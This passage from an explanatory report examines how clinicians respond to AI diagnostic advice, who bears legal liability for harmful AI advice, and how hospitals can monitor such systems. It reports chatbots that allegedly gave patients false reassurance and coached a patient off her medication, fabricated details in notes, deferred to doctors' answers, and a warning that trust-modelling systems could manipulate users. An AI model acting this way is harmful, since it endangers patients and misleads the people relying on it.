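| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the doubtful scores removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The paper's title says the method "increases false negatives" (missed treatments), but the increase is relative to clinicians working without AI. A hospital that already shows every score would probably not miss more treatments if it began hiding the doubtful ones, but a hospital with no AI system might miss about 11 more per 100 patients who need treatment if it adopted the method.

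Clinicians may have read the missing score as a "no", although all those in this group had confirmed that a hidden score indicated nothing about the diagnosis. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely and leaves pneumonia blank, pneumonia is easy to forget. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so the difference may have other causes.

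Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the later decline. Tiredness would affect both groups with AI equally, so the comparison between them is sounder. Jabbour and colleagues also knew the right diagnoses, so they could choose which scores to hide better than any real product could. They hid every wrong score and some right ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real system would show some of its errors and probably hide much more good advice.

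The message could be more useful if it stated what the clinician should check, such as "Pneumonia: not assessed, please check the X-ray and temperature" instead of "the model defers to you". Finding out whether such wording reduces the missed treatments would take a new trial.

### Marking doubtful advice

A system can instead show every answer and mark the doubtful ones, as Qazi and colleagues did in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. For one group, the display also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light confidence rating for each recommendation.

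According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of a light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Using several models guards against one model's overconfidence in its own answer.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages cases with wrong and correct advice, so it does not show how the cues affected each. Wrong advice is much rarer outside the trial, so the average effect there could be very different.

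If the cues made no difference when the advice was correct, the whole gain would have come from the three cases with errors, at 15.2 points each. In a clinic where the system errs in 10% of cases, physicians would then gain about 1.5 points on average. But if the cues also made physicians doubt correct advice and lose 2 points in those cases, the gain with wrong advice would have to be 17.2 points to produce the same trial result, and the cues would bring no benefit in the clinic (0.1 × 17.2 − 0.9 × 2 is about −0.1). Before buying such a feature, a hospital should therefore ask how much it changes physicians' scores when the advice is correct and when it is wrong.

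Planted errors may also be easier for the rating models to catch than real ones, because an LLM that would have given the right answer can recognise an error that a researcher inserted. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the other models may make the same one and turn the light green. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect. If the colours produced most of the effect, a green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light.

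### Adapting to the user's trust

The same cue may help a doctor who accepts too much of the AI's advice and harm one who rejects too much of it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tried changing what the system shows based on how much the user trusts it at that moment.

Doctors from an online recruitment panel each worked through 30 multiple-choice diagnoses with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer and learned who had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors had some reason to ignore advice even when they trusted the AI more, since it was right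 about 71% of the time and they were right 74% of the time on their own.

In later experiments, the system added reasons for its answer when a doctor's trust fell below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Both changes reduced the errors they targeted. Always showing the supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate, which agrees with Xu's results on persuasive explanations. Each group had only 20 doctors, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

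A pause is simpler to build. When trust was high, a compulsory ten-second wait after the AI's prediction reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted. The experiment included only lay people answering science questions. One wait per patient would add less than seven minutes to the day of a doctor who sees 40 patients. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", meant to persuade people with low trust, did not help, and it was untrue because the system did no extra work during the wait.

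This approach depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI, which is hard to measure outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.5). A clinic could ask doctors for a rating after each case, but busy doctors would soon choose numbers without thinking. They would also seldom find out whether they or the AI had been right, so their trust might reflect how convincing its answers sounded.

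High trust may also be deserved, and if the system is much more accurate than the doctor, raising doubts about its answers can do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that a system that models users' trust could use that information to manipulate them, and they want developers to tell users about the modelling. A supplier paid per use would have an incentive to persuade doubtful users while doing nothing about those who already trust the system.

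### When the doctor and the system disagree

Disagreement between the doctor and the system is useful because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. In the worked example, exactly one of them is right in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 69% of those (18 in 26). At those odds, the doctor shouldn't ignore the system's advice, but she should check it before following it.

The hospital could send cases where the doctor and the AI disagree to a second doctor. If she is right in 80% of them, overall accuracy rises from 91.0% to 92.8%, or about two more correct decisions per 100 patients. At five minutes a case, this takes 130 minutes per 100 patients. The real gain is probably smaller, because disputed cases tend to be hard for everyone. The method also fails if the AI copies the doctor's answer, as it often did in Everett's trial, because the disagreement then never appears.

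For dangerous conditions, the hospital can use a simpler rule and test the patient if either the doctor or the system recommends it. Suppose the doctor would recommend testing 80% of patients who have a clot, the system would recommend testing 90%, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss only 2% of these patients. But if the doctor would also recommend testing 20% of patients without a clot and the system 30%, the hospital would test 44% of patients without a clot. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the balance of benefit and harm that sets the action threshold.

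Everett's system handled disagreement by comparing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, then inviting the physician to discuss it. When the AI gave its advice after the physician, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The comparison is easy to produce, but the model left it out in 10% of those cases. A hospital that relies on the comparison needs a separate program to check that it appears.

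### Preparing the patient for the doctor

Patients can use a chatbot before an appointment, so that a doctor sees them soon after they get its advice. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without a referral. Their chatbot, PreA, asks about the patient's history and writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

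The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. The analysis included 2,069 people and 111 specialists.

| Average time in minutes | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's conversation with the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist's reading of the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |

After counting the time spent reading, each specialist saved just over a minute per patient. Patients spent about two minutes more in total, but could do the extra part while waiting. Help from staff made no significant difference. Patients who used PreA also found communication easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who didn't use it.

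Specialists rated PreA's report 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care and the usual report 1.73. The usual report is a very weak comparison because it contained only the patient's age and sex. A fairer comparison would be a short paper form that the patient filled in while waiting.

PreA gives specialists the AI's opinion first, so they might have adopted its suggestions. Tao and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing clinical notes, and could not reliably tell which patients had used PreA. They overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the AI's content. If PreA usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if every specialist copied its suggestions. Only cases where PreA's suggestions were wrong could reveal copying, and the researchers did not deliberately include any. The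 trial's main outcomes were also time and ratings, not whether the diagnosis was right.

### What a handover should contain

The specialists spent 15 seconds on each report. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 60 words in that time, so the most important facts have to come first. An invented handover for the chest-pain patient might begin like this:

> **Urgent: lung clot not ruled out.** The patient has been breathless since this morning, with sharp pain on breathing in. They report no leg swelling, recent surgery or long journey. The chatbot did not ask about previous clots or regular medicines, and pulse and blood oxygen have not been measured. The chatbot advised the patient to get assessed today. The patient is worried about the cost.

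The line for questions not asked is meant to keep clinicians from taking a blank for a "no", as they seemed to do in Jabbour's experiment. Each statement should also link to the patient's own words, because the physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes repeatedly had to correct details the system had made up. The doctor can then check the two or three facts that matter most by asking the patient again.

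Doctors need to know what the chatbot told the patient because they may have to correct that advice. In the Chinese field experiment on one-sided advice, patients with access to a chatbot were less likely to follow their doctor's instructions. A doctor who knows that the chatbot warned against antibiotics can explain why this patient needs them.

It is harder to decide whether the handover should suggest diagnoses. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. But those suggestions are also the part most likely to stop a doctor from thinking further. The system could hide them until the doctor records a first impression, but if that added 92 seconds, as in Everett's trial, it would take up about half of a three-minute consultation.

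A workable compromise is to name any dangerous cause at the top, where it affects how soon the doctor sees the patient, and to put the other suggestions below the facts. A doctor with only 15 seconds will then read the facts first, and one with more time can form an opinion before reading the other suggestions.

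## Deciding who answers for a harmful decision

Suppose a doctor reads an AI note that attributes a patient's sharp chest pain to a strained muscle. She sends the patient home, and the patient dies that night from a clot in the lung. The doctor made the decision, the hospital installed the system and the developer's model produced the advice, so each can blame the other two. A court may order any of them to pay, but liability does not always fall on whoever is most to blame. Anyone who builds or buys such a system has to plan for both liability and blame.

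### Four views of responsibility

Many doctors believe that clinicians answer for a decision because they make it. A German trainee interviewed by Dreher and colleagues said of the AI's answer, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." The doctor could have examined the patient and rejected the advice. She also holds a licence, and the patient knows where to find her. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it. But this argument depends on her ability to catch the error, and the Lahore trial gives reason to doubt that.

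Others hold the developer or the hospital mainly responsible, since they shape the decision before the doctor sees the case. The developer chooses how confident the advice sounds, and the hospital decides how long the doctor has to check it. They can also prevent mistakes more easily. If a model wrongly reassures the same kind of patient in 200 hospitals, the developer can correct it once, while thousands of doctors would each have to notice the error. The main objection is that neither has met the patient. A developer that had to pay for every mistake a competent doctor should catch might also withdraw a system that does more good than harm.

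Shared responsibility fits most cases better, because the harm usually results from several failures. Two people who could each have prevented a death may both be fully to blame for it, but their shares of the compensation must add up to 100%. Suppose a court awards a patient's family $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer. If each owes only their own share and the developer is bankrupt, the family loses $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which then has to try to recover the others' shares from them. But people who share responsibility may check less carefully when they think someone else is checking too.

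The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame because the makers cannot predict what the machine will do and the operators cannot control it. This might happen when a careful developer built the system, the hospital ran its own trial and the doctor relied reasonably on a good system. But a developer can measure how often errors occur, even though nobody can predict an individual one. A company that releases a system knowing that it errs in 10% of cases can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Insurance or strict liability can also compensate the family without finding anyone at fault. That still leaves what another philosopher, John Danaher, calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

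### A human kept to absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

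The doctor with an hour for 40 repeat prescriptions is in this position because she signs all of them, including those she had no time to check. Her heavy workload is enough to make her a shield for the hospital, even if the hospital never intended it. Utah's programme could put the physicians named on Doctronic's renewals in a similar position once the company checks only a sample.

Reasonable arguments support keeping a named person in such systems. Reviewers catch some errors, and patients need someone who can explain what happened. A physician asked to supervise a system can also refuse or set conditions, and may be paid for the work. These arguments hold if the person has the facts of the patient's case, time to consider them and the authority to overrule the system without penalty. If any of these is missing, whoever withheld it should bear more of the responsibility.

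### Negligence and defective products in American law

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and harmed them as a result. The standard of care is what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, and expert witnesses usually explain it to the jury. Whether the doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice does not by itself determine whether they met that standard.

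A claim can fail even when the advice was plainly bad, because the claimant must also prove that the advice caused the harm. American courts generally ask whether better care would more likely than not have prevented it. Suppose 30 in 100 patients with untreated clots die, and prompt treatment reduces this to 8. Treatment would have saved 22 of the 30 who died, or 73%, so a family could probably prove causation. If the patient asked for help so late that treatment would only have reduced deaths to 20, it would have saved 10 of the 30, or 33%. The family would lose under the usual rule, although some states compensate for a lost chance of survival.

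A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, but many American doctors are independent contractors. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying an unsafe system or ignoring reports of errors.

In a strict product liability claim, the patient has to show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that influences many courts, calls a design defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a health chatbot, the alternative might be a separate program that sends anyone with sudden breathlessness to urgent care. California also allows patients to argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

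The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. The Restatement defines products as tangible goods but also includes other things that people distribute and use similarly. In suits over a mass shooting, OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

The best argument against liability is that it would discourage people from sharing ideas. A federal appeals court gave this as one reason for rejecting claims against the publisher of an encyclopedia, after two people ate mushrooms that the book had identified as safe and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that developers facing broad liability would similarly restrict what chatbots can tell people, starting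 with some of the most useful information. The chest-pain patient could then lose the advice to go to hospital as well as the false reassurance.

Unlike an encyclopedia, which gives every reader the same page, a chatbot tells one person what their own symptoms mean, and can ask questions first. Its developer can also change its behaviour after release. FIRE itself accepts that free-speech law may treat a chatbot differently when it acts as a companion or an agent. The encyclopedia analogy therefore fits a general explanation of lung clots much better than it fits personal advice such as "your pain can wait until Monday".

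A recent ruling about medicines may also limit claims in California. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the state's Supreme Court refused to hold a drug company liable for delaying a safer drug when nobody claimed that the existing one was defective. If courts apply this to chatbots, an injured user would have to show that the model they used was defective, not just that the company had a better one in its laboratory.

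### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU part of what is disputed in the United States. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, so for an injury in 2027, which rules apply may depend on when the system went on sale.

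Injured people still have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so.
- It must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption, which the company can try to rebut.

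Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use. A hospital that develops a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and a hospital that substantially modifies someone else's system may become one. A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, but the patient's own carelessness can.

Developers have one important possible defence under the directive, because its introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the software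 generates the advice, so a tendency to reassure people wrongly is a defect in the software. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

The directive does not cover a doctor's negligence, which each country's own law governs. The European Commission proposed separate rules on fault in AI cases but dropped them in 2025.

### What medical regulators expect of doctors

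In its advice on AI and innovative technologies, the UK's General Medical Council, which registers doctors, says they are responsible for the decisions they take when using these tools. In its general standards, *Good medical practice* (2024), it also expects them to work within their competence and to raise concerns when equipment or systems put patients at risk. A doctor who knows she has no time to check the AI's advice therefore has a duty to report the problem as well as to try harder.

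American guidance is more specific. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in 2024. It holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendations once they choose to use it. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be prepared to explain why, and saying that the AI recommended it may not be enough. A doctor who doesn't follow it should document why. The guidance does not bind the boards, but it indicates how they may judge a complaint.

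These rules make sense for a doctor who chose her own tool. They fit less well when the hospital requires her to use one, and they do not apply to the developer, because medical boards discipline only people with licences.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors may also be blamed for disagreeing with an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who chose a cancer drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving the standard dose brought no similar protection.

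In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share rose to about 73% when an AI had found the bleed, and was about 50% when the AI had missed it too. The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, so an AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little reliable protection. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to blame the radiologist.

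The doctor can therefore face legal risk whether she follows the system's advice or rejects it. She may be negligent if she follows wrong advice that a competent doctor would have questioned, but if she rejects advice that turns out to be right, a lawyer can show the jury the warning she ignored. In the earlier worked example, she and the system disagree in at least 26% of cases, and in each of these there may be a record of what the system recommended. The legally safest course for her may be to order another test every time they disagree, even if that doesn't help the patient.

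Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about a hypothetical AI that recommends drug doses. The physicians regarded their own clinical judgement as the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they and their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl point out that fear of liability could make doctors hesitate to use their own judgement if they expect blame for disregarding the AI, or ignore the AI entirely if they expect blame whatever they do. They also cite research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk, and in which policy changes did not alter their perception of it. A better law might therefore take years to change what doctors do.

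Mock jurors read a short summary and don't hear expert witnesses or deliberate for days. Most American malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The experiments are fair evidence of how lay people react to a rejected warning, but not of how much a real verdict would change.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

A hospital might try to encourage careful checking by telling doctors who is responsible. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, an online trial with 96 Chinese physicians split evenly into four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes, rated their confidence and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

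One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that responsibility was shared equally. A third group had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders of who was accountable when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement.

| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
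| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Prompting physicians at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group, with a confidence interval from 4.3 to 20.7. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance. Its effect on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, was much clearer. Giving physicians full responsibility did not significantly change accuracy or calibration, which is evidence against the idea that blame alone makes doctors careful. But the physicians faced no risk of being sued over an online exercise, and those in the control group may have already assumed they were fully responsible.

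Each physician diagnosed ten cases, so the 12.5-point gain is little more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. The cases came from China's medical licensing examination, so they were tidier than those of real patients. Liu and Wu filed their plan with a preregistration service before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor accepted this because the risk of bias appeared low, but advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

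The trial does not show whether the prompts help physicians resist wrong advice, because Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong or how physicians did in those cases. Accuracy could rise substantially even if the prompts made physicians much worse at resisting it. Suppose that physicians were right half the time at first and GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time, independently. The control group would reach 59.2% accuracy if it corrected 23% of its mistakes when the AI was right and kept 80% of its right answers when the AI was wrong. The prompted group would reach 71.7% if it corrected 57% of such mistakes but kept only 20% of such right answers.

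The other results do not settle the question. Compared with the remaining two groups, physicians in the equal-sharing and prompted groups more often agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses, yet one of these groups had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest. Liu and Wu recorded the first diagnosis, the AI's advice and the final diagnosis, so they could calculate *a* and *r*.

It is also unclear whether responsibility caused the effect, since a prompt that said "please check this again" might work as well. The procedure sent physicians straight to the next case when they agreed with the AI, so it offered no help when both were wrong. A hospital could reasonably try such prompts, but should test them on advice with planted errors before relying on them.

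### The pastor's lawsuit

Scott Winters's case against OpenAI will test several of these arguments if it reaches judgment. According to Legal Newsline, he began using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, in June 2024 and gradually shared laboratory results and scans with it. His complaint alleges that the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and designed a treatment plan. The chatbot allegedly advised him to recover in a recliner after dizzy spells in June 2025, and on 13 July doctors found clots in both his lungs.

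His doctors reportedly concluded that the clots had probably formed because he had moved so little, so the chatbot's advice may have helped cause the condition it allegedly failed to recognise. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous and, after his hospital stay, urged him to avoid the rehabilitation his doctors recommended.

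In the complaint, Winters makes eight claims, including invasion of privacy and unfair competition, and argues that the on-screen notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes was an inadequate warning. He also argues that a court should presume negligence because OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and its new law on AI systems that imply a licensed person is giving advice. The new law took effect almost six months after Winters went to hospital, so it can hardly have applied to the conversations that allegedly harmed him. It may be more relevant to his request for orders about current products. He wants the court to order OpenAI to make the chatbot end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help, and to suspend ChatGPT's health feature until independent auditors approve it.

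OpenAI's public reply is that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, responds that ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility" (Tech Justice Law, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 (Reuters), so the request to withdraw it now matters less, although the model can still have been defective. In another case, OpenAI argued that a court should not hold it to a comparable duty, that of psychotherapists to warn the authorities about violent patients (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

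No ruling on Winters's claims has been reported. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 other suits against OpenAI in February. The plaintiffs in those suits allege psychological harm, and most sued months before Winters did. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not settle their merits.

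Causation may be the hardest issue for Winters. His wife is a nurse who wanted him to follow medical advice, so OpenAI can argue that he had good advice at home and chose to ignore it. He can reply that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to withdraw from her. California juries can split fault, so if one set his damages at $1 million but held him 30% responsible, he would receive $700,000.

A later suit makes a more specific claim about design. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over about 25 days, and that she died as a result. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but give less force to guidance on regulated medical advice.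 They argue that the company therefore knew how to build the limit that Wan needed. These allegations are also unproven, but they offer a feasible alternative design, which American design claims usually require.

### One wrong reassurance under four arrangements

Suppose the same system tells the same patient that the pain is muscular and not urgent, and the patient dies of a clot. The table shows where a legal claim in the United States would probably focus, though the details vary by state.

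| Arrangement | Likely main target | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor chooses to consult the tool | The doctor, and the hospital if it employs her | Would a competent doctor have tested for a clot anyway? |
| The hospital requires the tool | The hospital and the doctor | Did she have the time and authority to overrule it? |
| The patient uses a consumer app | The developer | Is the app a defective product, and would the patient otherwise have sought care? |
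| The system replies to patients without review | The hospital and the developer | Was it reasonable to let the system do this alone? |

When the tool is optional, the traditional view that the doctor is responsible works well, because she could examine the patient and didn't have to consult the tool. The developer will argue that it sold a tool to a trained professional who should have caught the error. That argument is weaker if the tool presented its answer as certain or hid the facts she needed to check it.

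A hospital that requires the tool takes on more responsibility, especially if its own trial showed that doctors often give in to wrong advice, because it then knew about the danger and could have changed the workflow. The doctor is still partly responsible, since a competent doctor may have to test for a clot regardless of the tool's advice. But blaming her alone would make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over.

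A consumer app has no clinician to share the blame, and the developer controls nearly everything except what the patient types and does. The developer may state in its terms of use that the app gives no medical advice, but a jury could compare those terms with the app's advertising and with what the chatbot said. This arrangement leaves patients most exposed, because they may be unable to recover any damages if the court decides that the chatbot's answer was protected information.

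Operators have the least excuse when their system acts alone, because they chose to remove the human check. They should answer for errors that the check would have caught. California's Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault. A doctor whose name appears on the system's reply should bear little of the blame if she never had a chance to read it.

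### What contracts and records must settle

A hospital and a developer can agree most of this before the first patient arrives. Their contract should settle at least these points:

1. The patients, users and tasks the system is for, and who may change them.
2. Who pays when the advice is wrong, including any cap on the developer's share, and whether both parties' insurance covers AI advice.
3. How much time doctors have for checking, and a guarantee that nobody will penalise them for overruling the system in good faith.
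4. How much notice the developer gives before it changes the model or its instructions, and who tests the new version.
5. Who can switch the system off, and who tells patients when its advice has harmed them.
6. What each party must record, how long it keeps the records, and how patients and courts can get them.

A contract between the hospital and the developer may cap the developer's share of damages. If the cap is $100,000 and a court awards $1 million against the hospital, the hospital may have to pay the other $900,000, even if the model's advice was the main cause of the harm. The contract binds only the parties who signed it, so it normally cannot take away the patient's right to sue.

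To let someone reconstruct the decision, records should include the information the system received, its version and instructions, the exact advice, when the doctor saw it and what she then did. The developer's copy isn't enough. Researchers at Binghamton University, quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), warn that when a chatbot's guidance causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". Patients who use a consumer app can protect themselves a little by saving the conversation.

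When a doctor disagrees with the system, a sentence explaining why is more useful than a standard phrase such as "AI output reviewed", which proves only that she saw the output. For example, she could write, "The AI suggested a strained muscle, but the breathlessness began suddenly, so I ordered a scan." This shows her judgement and takes about 20 seconds to write. At 26 disagreements per 100 patients, that adds about nine minutes. The hospital should also ask for an explanation when she follows advice that carries a serious risk, because if doctors had to explain only their disagreements, following the AI would seem to need no justification.

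## Watching the system in use

A hospital that keeps records in case of a lawsuit can also use them to check whether its doctors catch the system's mistakes. A trial before purchase can test how doctors respond to wrong advice, but the hospital can't rely on the results permanently, because the patients, the users and the model all change afterwards.

### What to record

Records kept for a lawsuit already show the advice, the doctor's response and her reasons. To measure how she uses the system, the hospital also needs her judgement before the advice and the patient's outcome. For the patient with sharp chest pain, the full record might look like this:

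| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Judgement before the advice | Strained muscle, send home |
| Advice, with the model version and the time it appeared | Clot not ruled out, test today |
| Judgement after the advice | Possible clot, scan today |
| Reason for accepting or overriding | The breathlessness began suddenly |
| Outcome | The scan found a clot |

The software can record a doctor's first judgement without a form by saving the clinical note just before the advice appears, then comparing it with the final note. But the doctor may have already thought of a diagnosis, such as a clot, and not yet written it down. In the comparison, her idea would then look as if it came from the system.

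Outcomes are harder to collect, because patients who recover rarely report back and those who get worse may go elsewhere. A hospital can phone a random sample of patients a week or two later and should record how many it could not reach.

### The trouble with acceptance rates

Suppliers can easily count how often users accept the advice. Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and doctors at each of two hospitals accept 90% of the answers.

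| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 810 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 100 | 10 |

Doctors at Hospital A reject every wrong answer, while those at Hospital B follow 90 wrong answers and are no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

Specialists can tell the hospitals apart by reviewing a sample of answers. Suppose they check 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each hospital, chosen at random. At Hospital A they find that none of the accepted answers and all of the rejected ones are wrong, while at Hospital B they find about ten wrong answers in each group. Checking only 20 rejected answers from each hospital would probably be enough, since all 20 would be wrong at Hospital A and about two at Hospital B.

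Estimating the number of accepted errors takes more work. If specialists check a sample of 100 from 900 accepted answers and find ten errors, the estimate for all 900 is about 90, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 160. The specialists should also judge each case before they see the advice, or they may defer to it too.

### Harmful advice in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced the most detailed evidence of this kind. In 2024 its clinicians could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of the visits in which clinicians had requested advice, comparing the first note, the advice and the final note.

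The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of these (58%) but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, so they appear to have preferred bad advice to good.

A more likely explanation is how the study counted adoption. The researchers re-examined the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. The study counted clinicians who then changed nothing as having adopted harmful advice, but counted them as having adopted beneficial advice only if they changed something. The comparison therefore partly measures how reluctant clinicians were to edit their notes. They changed nothing in 62% of visits, including 362 in which the AI had given helpful advice about a risk.

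### A checker that runs in the background

Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. It checks the record each time a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before they continue, but they can keep their decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging its warnings without showing them. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

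A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the warnings. The results below come from the main period, after the first month.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

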